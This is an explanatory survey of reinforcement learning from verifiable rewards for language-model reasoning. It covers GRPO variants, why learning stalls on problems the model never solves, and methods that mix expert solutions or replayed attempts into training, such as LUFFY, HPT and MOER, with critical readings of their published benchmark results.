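# Training reasoning models on expert solutions and on their own past attempts: effects on exploration and generalisation

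## How models learn from checkable answers, and why learning stalls on hard problems

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, most often in mathematics. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more probable. The method became widespread in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

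In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model that never solves a problem earns no reward on it and so learns nothing from it, yet these are the problems its trainers most want it to learn. Researchers have tried adding solutions from a stronger source, such as a larger model or a person, and reusing the model's own earlier correct solutions, which standard training discards after one round of updates. They still disagree about how well either method works and what its drawbacks are. Most of the public evidence comes from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics. These are far smaller than the models AI companies sell, and the results may not hold at larger sizes.

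### Writing an answer as a series of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of reinforcement learning (RL). The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old one with the new token added to the end, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The policy (the rule that assigns probabilities to actions) is the model itself. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete.

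Some notation will help. Write $q$ for a problem and $\tau$ for a rollout, meaning one complete attempt that a model samples. Write $\pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid q, \tau_{<t})$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the $t$-th token of the attempt, given the problem and the earlier tokens. The reward is then

$$R(\tau) = 1 \text{ if the final answer is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

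The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the known answer. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) use an open-source checker for this in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* and give no extra reward for format or length. The program checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches it through a bad argument earns the same reward of 1 as one with sound reasoning.

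Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the older way to teach a model to solve problems, needs a full worked solution for every problem, and training raises the probability of each token in that solution. RLVR needs only the final answer, but it gives the model much less information to learn from, just one bit for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens.

### The group and the advantage

A reward of 1 means little without something to compare it with. If the model solves a problem nine times in ten, another success is no news. RL algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below what one would expect on that problem. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, gets the expectation from a second network, typically about as large as the model in training. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues removed that network in *DeepSeekMath*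 (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and scores each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, and every token in that rollout receives it. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight is right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If four of the eight are right, each right rollout gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

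Training then maximises this objective, averaged over problems:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|}\min\big[r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. The importance ratio $r_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$, the version of the model that generated the rollout. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises divergence from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{ref}$. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Many later studies, including that of Yan and colleagues, set it to zero, which removes the term.

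Most of the work on expert traces and replay uses a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes two of the divisions. It drops the division by length, $1/|\tau_i|$, because this spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens. Each token of a 2,000-token wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty it would receive in a 500-token one, so the model's wrong answers tend to grow longer. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, leaving $A_i = R(\tau_i) - \text{mean}$. With one success in eight rollouts, the correct rollout's advantage falls from 2.65 to 0.875, the roughly threefold drop that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes for groups of that size.

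Removing the standard deviation also changes how much weight each problem gets. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that in large groups GRPO weights a small improvement on a problem by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it. The weight is about 4.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 2 for one it solves half the time. Dr. GRPO weights both improvements equally. In their simulation, the mean solve rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO after the same number of steps. Each problem in the simulation has its own single parameter, so learning on one doesn't help with another, and the size of the gap may not carry over to a language model. Even so, studies that build on Dr. GRPO start from a baseline that gives hard problems less weight than GRPO does.

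### When every attempt fails

Take a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, and sample the usual eight rollouts. The chance that all eight fail is

$$0.99^8 \approx 0.92.$$

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. In a batch of 128 problems this hard, about ten would have a success to learn from.

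Sampling more rollouts per problem helps, but slowly. *DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64. At a solve rate of 1%, all 64 rollouts fail 53% of the time. A better than even chance of at least one success requires 69 rollouts, and a 95% chance requires 299. At a solve rate of 0.1%, both rollout counts are about ten times higher.

Bay and Yearick make the general point exact. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are right, the GRPO update on a problem (for the first step on fresh rollouts) equals

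$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction that makes the right rollouts more probable and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for the wrong ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It peaks when the group splits evenly and vanishes when the group is unanimous, whether all wrong or all right. A group is therefore silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

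Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, solved each one in 64 attempts. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal at a group size of eight, and 17% at a group size of 64. Both figures combine problems that are too hard with problems that are too easy, and they describe one fixed model, whereas the mix shifts during training as the model improves. Bay and Yearick also count 11.2% of the problems as giving no signal at any group size, because the model either never solved them (4.0%) or always did (7.2%). That slightly overstates the share, since some of the "never solved" problems are ones the model can occasionally solve. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail 64 times in a row more often than not.

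One common response is to skip groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, which avoids wasted updates. The algorithm DAPO keeps sampling until it has groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses the same rule. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO also learned fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as much sampling. The filter doesn't help with problems the model never solves, because it discards every group from them.

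Pass@k, a standard measure of ability, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, pass@8 is about 8% and pass@64 about 47%. When RL samples attempts in groups of eight, pass@8 is the expected share of groups that contain a success, so a model with low pass@8 on its training problems will have little to train on. Researchers disagree about whether RL can raise pass@k at large $k$ or only turns rare successes into reliable ones.

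Success also depends on variety among the attempts. The usual measure is entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid q, \tau_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid q, \tau_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and researchers average the result over positions. A model torn evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 at that position; one that favours a token by 99 to 1 has 0.06. When entropy falls to near zero across the board (entropy collapse), the eight rollouts become near-copies of each other, and a group that fails once will tend to fail eight times.

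With weak models, training can collapse rather than just stall. Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by ordinary RLVR on two sets of problems, an easier set of 7,300 that DeepSeek-R1 could solve within 2,000 tokens and a harder set of 25,400 that it could solve within 4,000. The training reward rose on the easier set but fell to zero on the harder one. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure with the same model in *ExGRPO*, where rewards stayed low and entropy then exploded.

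Groups that give no learning signal cannot explain a collapse on their own, because a zero update leaves the model unchanged. A plausible cause is the entropy bonus, a small term that Yan and colleagues add to the objective to keep the model's choices varied. Once the signal from correct answers fades, most of the remaining update comes from this bonus, which pushes the model towards randomness. This is conjecture, but it fits the exploding entropy and suggests that some of these failures depend on training settings as well as problem difficulty.

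### Learning from text the current model did not write

If none of the current model's attempts succeed, it has to train on successful solutions from elsewhere. These are off-policy data, meaning text that an older version of the model or another source produced. Text from the current model is called on-policy. Off-policy data enter RLVR in three ways, which differ greatly in how closely the data resemble what the current model would produce.

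- **Lag.** Trainers usually sample a large batch and then make several updates on it. Yan and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both sample rollouts for 128 problems and update on 64 at a time, so the second update uses rollouts from a model one step older. The gap is so small that most people still call this on-policy training. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch and had no lag at all.
- **Storage.** A replay buffer keeps rollouts for reuse many updates later. The author is still the same model, but at an earlier stage of training.
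- **Outside traces.** A trace is the written reasoning and answer of one attempt, whoever produced it. When the writer is another model or a person, the text may contain steps that the model in training would almost never take.

The importance ratio exists to correct for such gaps. Let $\mu$ stand for whatever produced the data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)R(\tau) = \sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}R(\tau)\right],$$

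$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)} = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid q,\tau_{<t})}{\mu(\tau_t \mid q,\tau_{<t})} = \prod_t r_t.$$

So we can estimate how well the current model would do using text from another source, $\mu$, if we weight each trace by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under $\mu$. The formula is exact as long as $\mu$ gives some probability to every trace the current model might write.

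Each trace's weight is a product of per-token ratios, so its variance can grow very quickly with length even when the two models are similar. Suppose that at every position the source chose between two tokens at 50–50, while the current model leans 55–45. The ratio of the current model's probability to the source's is then either 1.1 or 0.9 at each token, with an average of exactly 1. Over 100 tokens the product still averages 1, but its variance is $1.01^{100}-1$, or about 1.7. Over 1,000 tokens the variance is about 21,000. A typical trace of that length gets a weight of 0.007, and the average stays at 1 only because a very rare trace gets an enormous weight. An estimate from a few dozen traces will therefore nearly always be far too low, and occasionally far too high. Reasoning traces often run to several thousand tokens, which makes the problem worse.

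GRPO, like PPO before it, avoids the product by giving each token its own ratio and ignoring the ratios of the tokens before it. This approximation is good only while the two models are close, and clipping helps keep them close. Take $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a rollout with a positive advantage. Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, the clipped term stops growing, so the token gets no further push. With a negative advantage, the push stops after a fall of 20%. Clipping makes training more stable because no single token can move the model far in one batch. However, it also makes the objective biased and slows learning on rare tokens. A token with probability 0.5 can climb to 0.6 before the push stops, while one with probability 0.01 can climb only to 0.012. DAPO sets the upper and lower limits separately, which allows a looser upper limit, and *Reasoning Curriculum* uses that form.

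These methods were not designed for outside traces, meaning solutions written by a person or another model. If an expert gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 0.002, and the update is multiplied by that number. This correction is statistically valid, but it nearly eliminates the update on the steps the model most needs to learn. Often the ratio can't be computed at all, because a person has no recorded token probabilities and another model may split text into different tokens. Anyone who trains on outside traces must therefore decide what to use instead.

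### The shared test bed

Much of the research on these remedies uses the same models, data and tests. The main model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. Llama-3.1-8B is often used as the weaker model. The training problems come from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues started with its default subset of 94,000 problems, removed solutions that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens, and kept about 45,000 problems, each with a checked solution. Zhan and colleagues train on the same set.

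Six benchmarks test mathematics: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. AIME and AMC are small competition sets, so both groups average accuracy over 32 runs on them (avg@32). They use a single attempt (pass@1) on the rest. Three multiple-choice benchmarks test transfer to subjects outside the training field: ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (academic exams in many subjects).

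Ordinary on-policy RL already does well here. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 19.0 to 45.5 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 15.4 to 57.3 on the other three. These gains overstate the method's effect, because the untrained model's accuracy varies widely with the wording of the prompt. It is more useful to compare methods after training, when they differ by a few points. Zhan and colleagues trained their own on-policy baseline on the same data and report averages of 45.3 and 56.4, but their results on AMC and GPQA-Diamond differ from Yan and colleagues' by about three points. A gap of one point in the averages, or three on a single test, is therefore weak evidence that one method beats another.

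Both papers report identical scores for SFT and for SFT followed by RL, down to the decimal on every benchmark. A common test bed makes results easy to compare, but if those baselines were faulty, every comparison that relied on them would be faulty too.

### Four ways past the stall

Yan and colleagues favour mixed-policy training, which combines expert traces with the model's fresh rollouts in a single stage. Advocates of prefixes would instead give the model the opening of a known solution and let it finish the rest, so that its own sampling can reach a correct answer. Zhan and colleagues would train the model on its own past successes, selected from a replay buffer, before using an outside teacher. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defends the older two-stage recipe, imitation of expert traces followed by ordinary on-policy RL, and attributes the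 reported gains of mixed-policy methods to software bugs that had weakened the baselines.

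## The case for mixing expert solutions into training

When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO has nothing correct to compare the failures with. Mixed-policy training puts a correct solution from a stronger source into the group. The best-known version is LUFFY, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2025, and most later methods build on it or are compared with it.

RL can't reward a step the model never takes. SFT can teach such a step, but it trains the model to imitate the expert on every problem, including those the model already solves in its own way, and it makes no use of the model's mistakes. Putting the expert's solution in the RL group lets the model imitate the expert on problems it fails and practise its own solutions on the rest, without anyone having to decide in advance when imitation should stop.

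### One expert trace among eight

LUFFY fills each group of eight with seven of the model's own rollouts and one trace by DeepSeek-R1. The training set contains only traces with correct answers, so the expert's reward is always 1. Yan and colleagues compute advantages as Dr. GRPO does, without the standard deviation. If $k$ of the model's seven rollouts are right, the mean is $(k+1)/8$, and

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{7-k}{8}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{k+1}{8}.$$

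| Model's correct rollouts, out of 7 | Advantage of each correct trace, including the expert's | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Expert's share of the positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 100% |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 6 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 14% |
| 7 | 0 | none | none |

The expert trace always has the same advantage as the model's own correct rollouts, and its share of the update shrinks only as the number of correct rollouts grows. The share shrinks more slowly than the last column suggests, because the objective sums contributions over tokens and DeepSeek-R1's traces are longer than the model's rollouts early in training. Yan and colleagues write that the model's own rollouts "take precedence" once they start to succeed, but the formula does not favour them over the expert trace.

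Mixing in expert solutions restores the training signal on hard problems. A mixed group gives no signal only if all seven of the model's own rollouts succeed, which practically never happens at a solve rate of 1%. On easy problems, mixed groups are slightly more likely to give no signal. At a solve rate of 90%, 48% of mixed groups give none, compared with 43% of ordinary groups.

### Setting the expert's probability to 1

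Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1 in the importance ratio for expert tokens, so the ratio equals the model's own probability of the token. They therefore don't need matching tokens or recorded probabilities, and can use any collection of written solutions.

They also drop clipping for the expert's tokens, which makes no difference because clipping would never affect those tokens. Their stated reason is that it would be unbalanced with a denominator of 1. But with that denominator the ratio is a probability, so it can't exceed $1+\varepsilon$, the threshold above which clipping takes effect when the advantage is positive. The lower threshold matters only when the advantage is negative, and the expert's advantage is never negative.

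The theory is harder to rescue. Yan and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for updates with importance weights and hold that setting the expert's probability to 1 preserves it. The theorem assumes a smooth objective $J$ (with constant $L$), gradients no larger than $\sigma$, and weights that clipping keeps between a positive floor $\underline{w}$ and a ceiling $\overline{w}$. With a suitable step size, after $K$ steps,

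$$\min_{k<K}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta^k)\|^2 \ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J^*-J^0)\,L\,\overline{w}}{K\,\underline{w}}},$$

where $J^0$ and $J^*$ are the starting and best values of the objective. The gradient therefore shrinks towards zero, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ in its squared size.

In practice, LUFFY sets no positive lower limit on its weights. The weight on an expert token is the model's probability of that token, which can be arbitrarily small, and LUFFY doesn't clip it. If the rarest token has a probability of one in a million, the convergence bound is a thousand times looser than with equal weights, and training would need a million times as many steps to compensate. There is no upper limit either, because the best-performing version of LUFFY also removes clipping from the model's own rollouts, whose ratios can exceed 1.

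Setting the expert's probability to 1 causes a deeper problem. If this applies to every possible token, the probabilities add up to the size of the vocabulary instead of 1. If it applies only to the tokens the expert wrote, every other solution has zero probability, which breaks the condition that importance sampling relies on. Either way, the weighted average no longer estimates how well the model would do by itself. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* that the choice "introduces much bias". They add that SFT also lacks a full justification from the standpoint of RL, because no realistic set of demonstrations covers all the paths a model could take.

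The proof also moves the weight outside an average over training samples. That step is valid only if the weight is unrelated to the sample, but in LUFFY the weight is the model's probability of that sample. The theorem is therefore best read as a result about a simpler algorithm. Even for that algorithm, it shows only that training converges, not that the resulting model reasons well, so the evidence for LUFFY has to come from experiments.

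### Why the unlikely tokens need more weight

Yan and colleagues got disappointing results from plain mixing, in which they set the expert's probability to 1 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off and ended about where it did with on-policy RL, while entropy collapsed much faster.

The cause lies in the ratio. For an expert token to which the model gives probability $\pi$, the objective contains the term $\pi A$. Its gradient is

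$$A\,\nabla\pi = A\,\pi\,\nabla\log\pi,$$

so the weight on the log-probability gradient is $\pi$ itself. SFT maximises $\log\pi$ directly, which gives every token a weight of 1. Plain mixing therefore weights a token with probability 0.9 ninety times as heavily as one with probability 0.01. The model learns most where it already agrees with the expert and almost nothing from the steps it would not have taken.

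This also explains the fall in entropy. The push on a token's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is also multiplied by $1-\pi$, since a token near certainty has little room to rise. The product $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest at $\pi = 0.5$, so plain mixing pushes hardest where the model splits its probability about evenly between two tokens, and these positions contribute much of the entropy.

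Yan and colleagues' remedy, policy shaping, replaces the ratio $x$ with

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{x+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1.$$

Since $f'(\pi) = \gamma/(\pi+\gamma)^2$, the weight on the log-probability gradient becomes

$$f'(\pi)\,\pi = \frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi+\gamma)^2}.$$

| Model's probability of the expert's token | Plain mixing | With shaping | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 1 |
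| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.139 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |

Shaping raises the weight on tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and lowers it on all others. The weight peaks at 0.25, for tokens with a probability of $\gamma$. Very rare tokens gain at most tenfold, so a token with a probability of 0.001 still gets only about a hundredth of the weight it would get under SFT. Much of the effect comes from reducing the weight on likely tokens, with a cut of nine tenths for a token at 0.9. LUFFY amounts to a gentle form of imitation that concentrates on tokens the model gives some probability but wouldn't usually choose.

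The entropy of on-policy RL fell to nearly zero after about 200 steps, while LUFFY's stayed higher throughout and even rose at times, for instance between steps 200 and 250. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign of continued exploration. But part of the higher entropy follows from the weights, since raising the probability of tokens that start at around 0.1 spreads the distribution out whether or not those tokens lead to anything useful.

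High entropy can also be a sign of instability. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, reran LUFFY and found that it became unstable late in training. When they made four updates per batch of rollouts instead of two, it collapsed midway as entropy exploded. They attribute the instability to the lack of clipping on the model's own rollouts. Without clipping, a token whose probability has risen sharply since the model wrote the rollout gets a large probability ratio and so a large update, and each further update on the same batch makes this worse.

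### The published results in mathematics

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yan and colleagues report average scores across the six mathematics benchmarks of 50.1 for LUFFY, 45.5 for on-policy RL, 44.1 for SFT and 48.2 for SFT followed by RL. The two SFT figures are unreliable because *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* later found those baselines faulty. The comparison with on-policy RL does not involve SFT, so it is unaffected.

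That 4.6-point lead varies by benchmark. LUFFY scored 57.2 on OlympiadBench against 46.8, and 23.1 on AIME 2025 against 15.3. It gained about three points on MATH-500 and AMC and lost nearly two on Minerva. Yan and colleagues call the overall result statistically significant, based on a test that repeatedly resamples the results. This test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the training run. They also tried five values of $\gamma$ and kept the one with the highest score. They report that score as the same 50.1, so they apparently used the same benchmarks to tune the method and to evaluate it, which would inflate LUFFY's score a little.

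The ablation is more informative than the headline.

| Training | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| On-policy RL | 45.5 |
| On-policy RL with shaping | 42.0 |
| On-policy RL without clipping | 44.9 |
| Plain mixing | 44.4 |
| Mixing with shaping | 47.8 |
| Mixing with shaping, without clipping on the model's own rollouts | 50.1 |

Adding an expert trace to the group with no other change scored slightly below on-policy RL. Shaping added 3.4 points, and removing clipping added another 2.3. Yan and colleagues also tried each change separately in on-policy RL, and neither helped, so the benefit seems to need the expert's text. They think removing clipping helps because the expert trace pulls the model away from the version that generated the rollouts, so more of the rollouts' tokens are clipped and stop contributing to the update. But removing clipping accounts for nearly half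 of LUFFY's lead over on-policy RL, and Zhong and colleagues blame it for LUFFY's instability.

LUFFY also beat on-policy RL on three other models. It averaged 38.0 against 30.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 40.7 against 35.2 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 13.2 against 9.6 on Llama-3.1-8B.

The Llama experiments come closest to testing the original argument. LUFFY's training reward rose steadily on the easier set of problems and also on the harder one, where on-policy RL had collapsed. This is as expected if a guaranteed success in each group is enough to keep the model learning. However, the only evidence from the harder set is training rewards. The score of 13.2 comes from a model trained on the easier set, and it is below the 17.1 that Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored on the same tests.

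Yan and colleagues measured how closely the models' solutions to 1,000 unseen problems matched DeepSeek-R1's, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in short runs of words. SFT, which only imitates, scored 57.5, LUFFY scored 44.8, and on-policy RL, which only practises, scored 8.8. By this measure LUFFY is much closer to SFT than to on-policy RL, although Yan and colleagues call its imitation selective, and its solutions are shorter than the SFT model's, averaging 2,832 tokens against 4,646.

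LUFFY also took less time to train than SFT followed by RL, at 77 hours on eight GPUs compared with 130, mainly because the SFT model wrote long rollouts. When Yan and colleagues trained LUFFY for the full 130 hours, its average score rose only to 50.4.

### Calling on the expert only after failure

LUFFY keeps the expert's solution in the group even when the model has solved the problem in five of its seven attempts. Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), by Lv and colleagues, uses the expert's solution only when the model rarely or never succeeds. It samples eight rollouts for each problem. For the Qwen models, it does SFT on the expert's solution if all eight fail, and otherwise does RL only on the model's own rollouts. For Llama-3.1-8B, which fails more often, it switches to SFT whenever two or fewer of the eight succeed.

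Lv and colleagues support this with a common formula for the whole family. Every update, they show, has the form

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\ \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\ \hat{A}\ \nabla\pi_\theta,$$

where the first factor switches off updates that clipping would block and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a probability to divide by. SFT divides by the current model's probability and sets the advantage to 1. GRPO divides by the probability under the version that wrote the rollout. LUFFY, before shaping, divides by 1. They derive the formula from a single objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the expert, and conclude that SFT and RL do not intrinsically conflict.

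The formula helps show what each method changes, but the conclusion is too strong, because any two goals can be added together and called a single objective. If the expert's way of solving a problem differs from the way that earns this model the most reward, the two terms conflict, and the size of the penalty determines which has more influence.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT averaged 52.7, against 49.8 for Lv and colleagues' run of LUFFY and 43.1 for GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B it reached 18.2, but Lv and colleagues copied the LUFFY and on-policy RL scores for that model from Yan and colleagues, who trained with a learning rate a fifth as large. Some of HPT's lead on Llama may therefore come from the different training settings.

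They also count individual problems on MATH-500, where HPT solved 43 that LUFFY missed and LUFFY solved 16 that HPT missed. That is a net gain for HPT of 27 problems in 500, or 5.4 points. But in their main results, HPT leads LUFFY by only 0.8 points on the same benchmark. The two comparisons can't both be based on the same set of answers, so the counts are poor evidence of which problems HPT solves that LUFFY doesn't.

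ReLIFT, the method in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), also uses expert solutions only where the model fails, but it alternates between RL and SFT. During ordinary RL, it puts the hardest questions, with expert solutions, into a buffer. When the buffer holds enough for a batch, the model takes one SFT step on them and returns to RL. As the model improves, fewer questions qualify and the SFT steps become rarer. ReLIFT has the practical advantage of needing expert solutions only for the hardest questions, whereas LUFFY uses one for every problem. In Zhong and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ReLIFT and LUFFY scored about the same, at 48.6 and 48.4, but on the 1.5-billion-parameter model ReLIFT scored four points lower than LUFFY.

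Evidence is mixed on whether to use expert solutions only when the model fails. Zhong and colleagues tested a variant that inserted the full expert trace only in place of a wrong rollout. It averaged 47.1, while a version with the same loss and the trace in every group averaged 48.6. HPT's results favour restricting the expert to failures. However, the two experiments differ in the loss as well as the timing, since HPT uses full-strength SFT, so they don't settle the question.

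### Letting the expert's weight change during training

A simpler alternative is to add an SFT loss on the expert trace to the RL loss. Yan and colleagues scored 40.1 with this approach, well below on-policy RL. But in *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a plain sum of the two losses did better than RL alone. The result seems to depend on how much weight each loss gets.

Fu and colleagues set the weights by entropy. Their method applies both an SFT loss and a LUFFY-style RL loss to the expert trace, and trains on the model's own right and wrong rollouts alongside. With $H$ for the model's current entropy, the weights on imitation and on the model's own correct rollouts are

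$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\,e^{H}.$$

At an entropy of 0.1, the weight on imitating expert solutions is about 0.45 and the weight on the model's own successes is about 0.11. At an entropy of 1, they are about 0.18 and 0.27. The model therefore imitates less when its entropy is high, which limits the disruption from unfamiliar text. When its entropy falls too low, its own successes count for less, which slows the convergence towards near-identical rollouts.

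The SRFT paper reports an average of 59.1, but on five benchmarks that exclude AIME 2025. LUFFY's published scores on those five average 55.5. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version of SRFT because no public code was available, and it averaged about 50 on the same five benchmarks.

The ablation doesn't show whether entropy is the right signal. Fixing the imitation weight at 1 lowered performance by 4.0 points, and fixing the other weight at 1 lowered it by 2.9. But the entropy formula keeps the imitation weight at or below 0.5, so the fixed version weighted imitation at least twice as heavily at every step. A smaller constant, such as 0.3, might have worked as well as the entropy formula.

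CHORD, from *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), lowers the weight on imitation on a preset schedule, from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, and then keeps it there. In the paper's experiments with an instruction-tuned model, a fixed weight could do worse than pure RL, apparently because constant imitation interferes with the way such a model already reasons. Imitating an expert's wordy reasoning helped in mathematics but could hurt in tool use.

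CHORD also adds a weight for each token, but unlike LUFFY it gives very little weight to tokens the model would almost never write. According to Zhong and colleagues, the weight on the log-probability gradient is $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the token. The weight is 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9, so it favours tokens the model is undecided about. LUFFY treats the rare tokens as the reason to use an expert at all, while CHORD treats them as a source of instability.

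Zhong and colleagues tried both LUFFY's loss and CHORD's in their own method. The average mathematics score was 48.2 with LUFFY's loss and 48.9 with CHORD's, too small a difference to show which is better. They describe all the losses in this family as softened versions of SFT. At least for benchmark scores in mathematics, exactly how a loss softens SFT seems to matter less than the papers' arguments would lead one to expect.

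Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, go further and remove the expert after the first 50 of 265 steps. They train small models to answer questions by searching a collection of documents several times, a task on which the untrained models rarely find the evidence and soon stop searching. Only four expert trajectories, placed in the early groups, give the model examples of repeated searching. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 22.6% of questions correctly, against 11.9% for the best competing method with the same number of rollouts. It searched about three times per question, while models trained with the other methods searched about once or not at all. The method also rewards the model for finding evidence and resumes promising partial attempts. Han and colleagues think these additions are necessary, so the improvement can't be attributed to the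 four trajectories alone.

### Turning the expert's solution into the model's own

Researchers can soften the loss on expert text the model would never write, or they can change the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, work with models that operate a computer by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Their expert is a system in which several components share the planning and execution, and some of its actions have no equivalent for the single model they train. Mixing the expert's traces into training, even after converting their format, could leave that model worse than training it with GRPO alone.

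Their method, BEPA, has GPT-4o turn each expert trace into a short plan in plain language. The model being trained then carries out the plan, and BEPA keeps the attempt if it succeeds. This worked for 88 of 115 expert traces. During RL, when all eight rollouts on a task fail, BEPA replaces one of them with the stored attempt and leaves the plan out of the prompt. Whenever the model solves a task unaided, one of its new successes replaces the stored attempt. Expert-guided attempts thus gradually disappear from the data, leaving something close to a replay buffer. Because the model wrote the stored text, BEPA can compute a proper importance ratio instead of assuming a probability of 1.

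On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, the model's success rate rose from 22.9% to 32.1% after training. On the 241 tasks held out of training, it rose from 5.7% to 10.3%, or about eleven more tasks, so roughly two thirds of the overall gain came from tasks in the training set. BEPA suits cases where the expert and learner act very differently, but it only helps on tasks the model can complete by following the plan.

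MOER, Zhong and colleagues' own method, includes the full expert trace in the group for the first 50 steps. After that, the expert's part of the reasoning shrinks smoothly to a tenth of its length, and the model writes the rest. If the finished solution is wrong, MOER replaces it with the full expert trace, so the guided entry in the group is always correct. Without this fallback, the average dropped from 49.1 to 46.2 and training collapsed.

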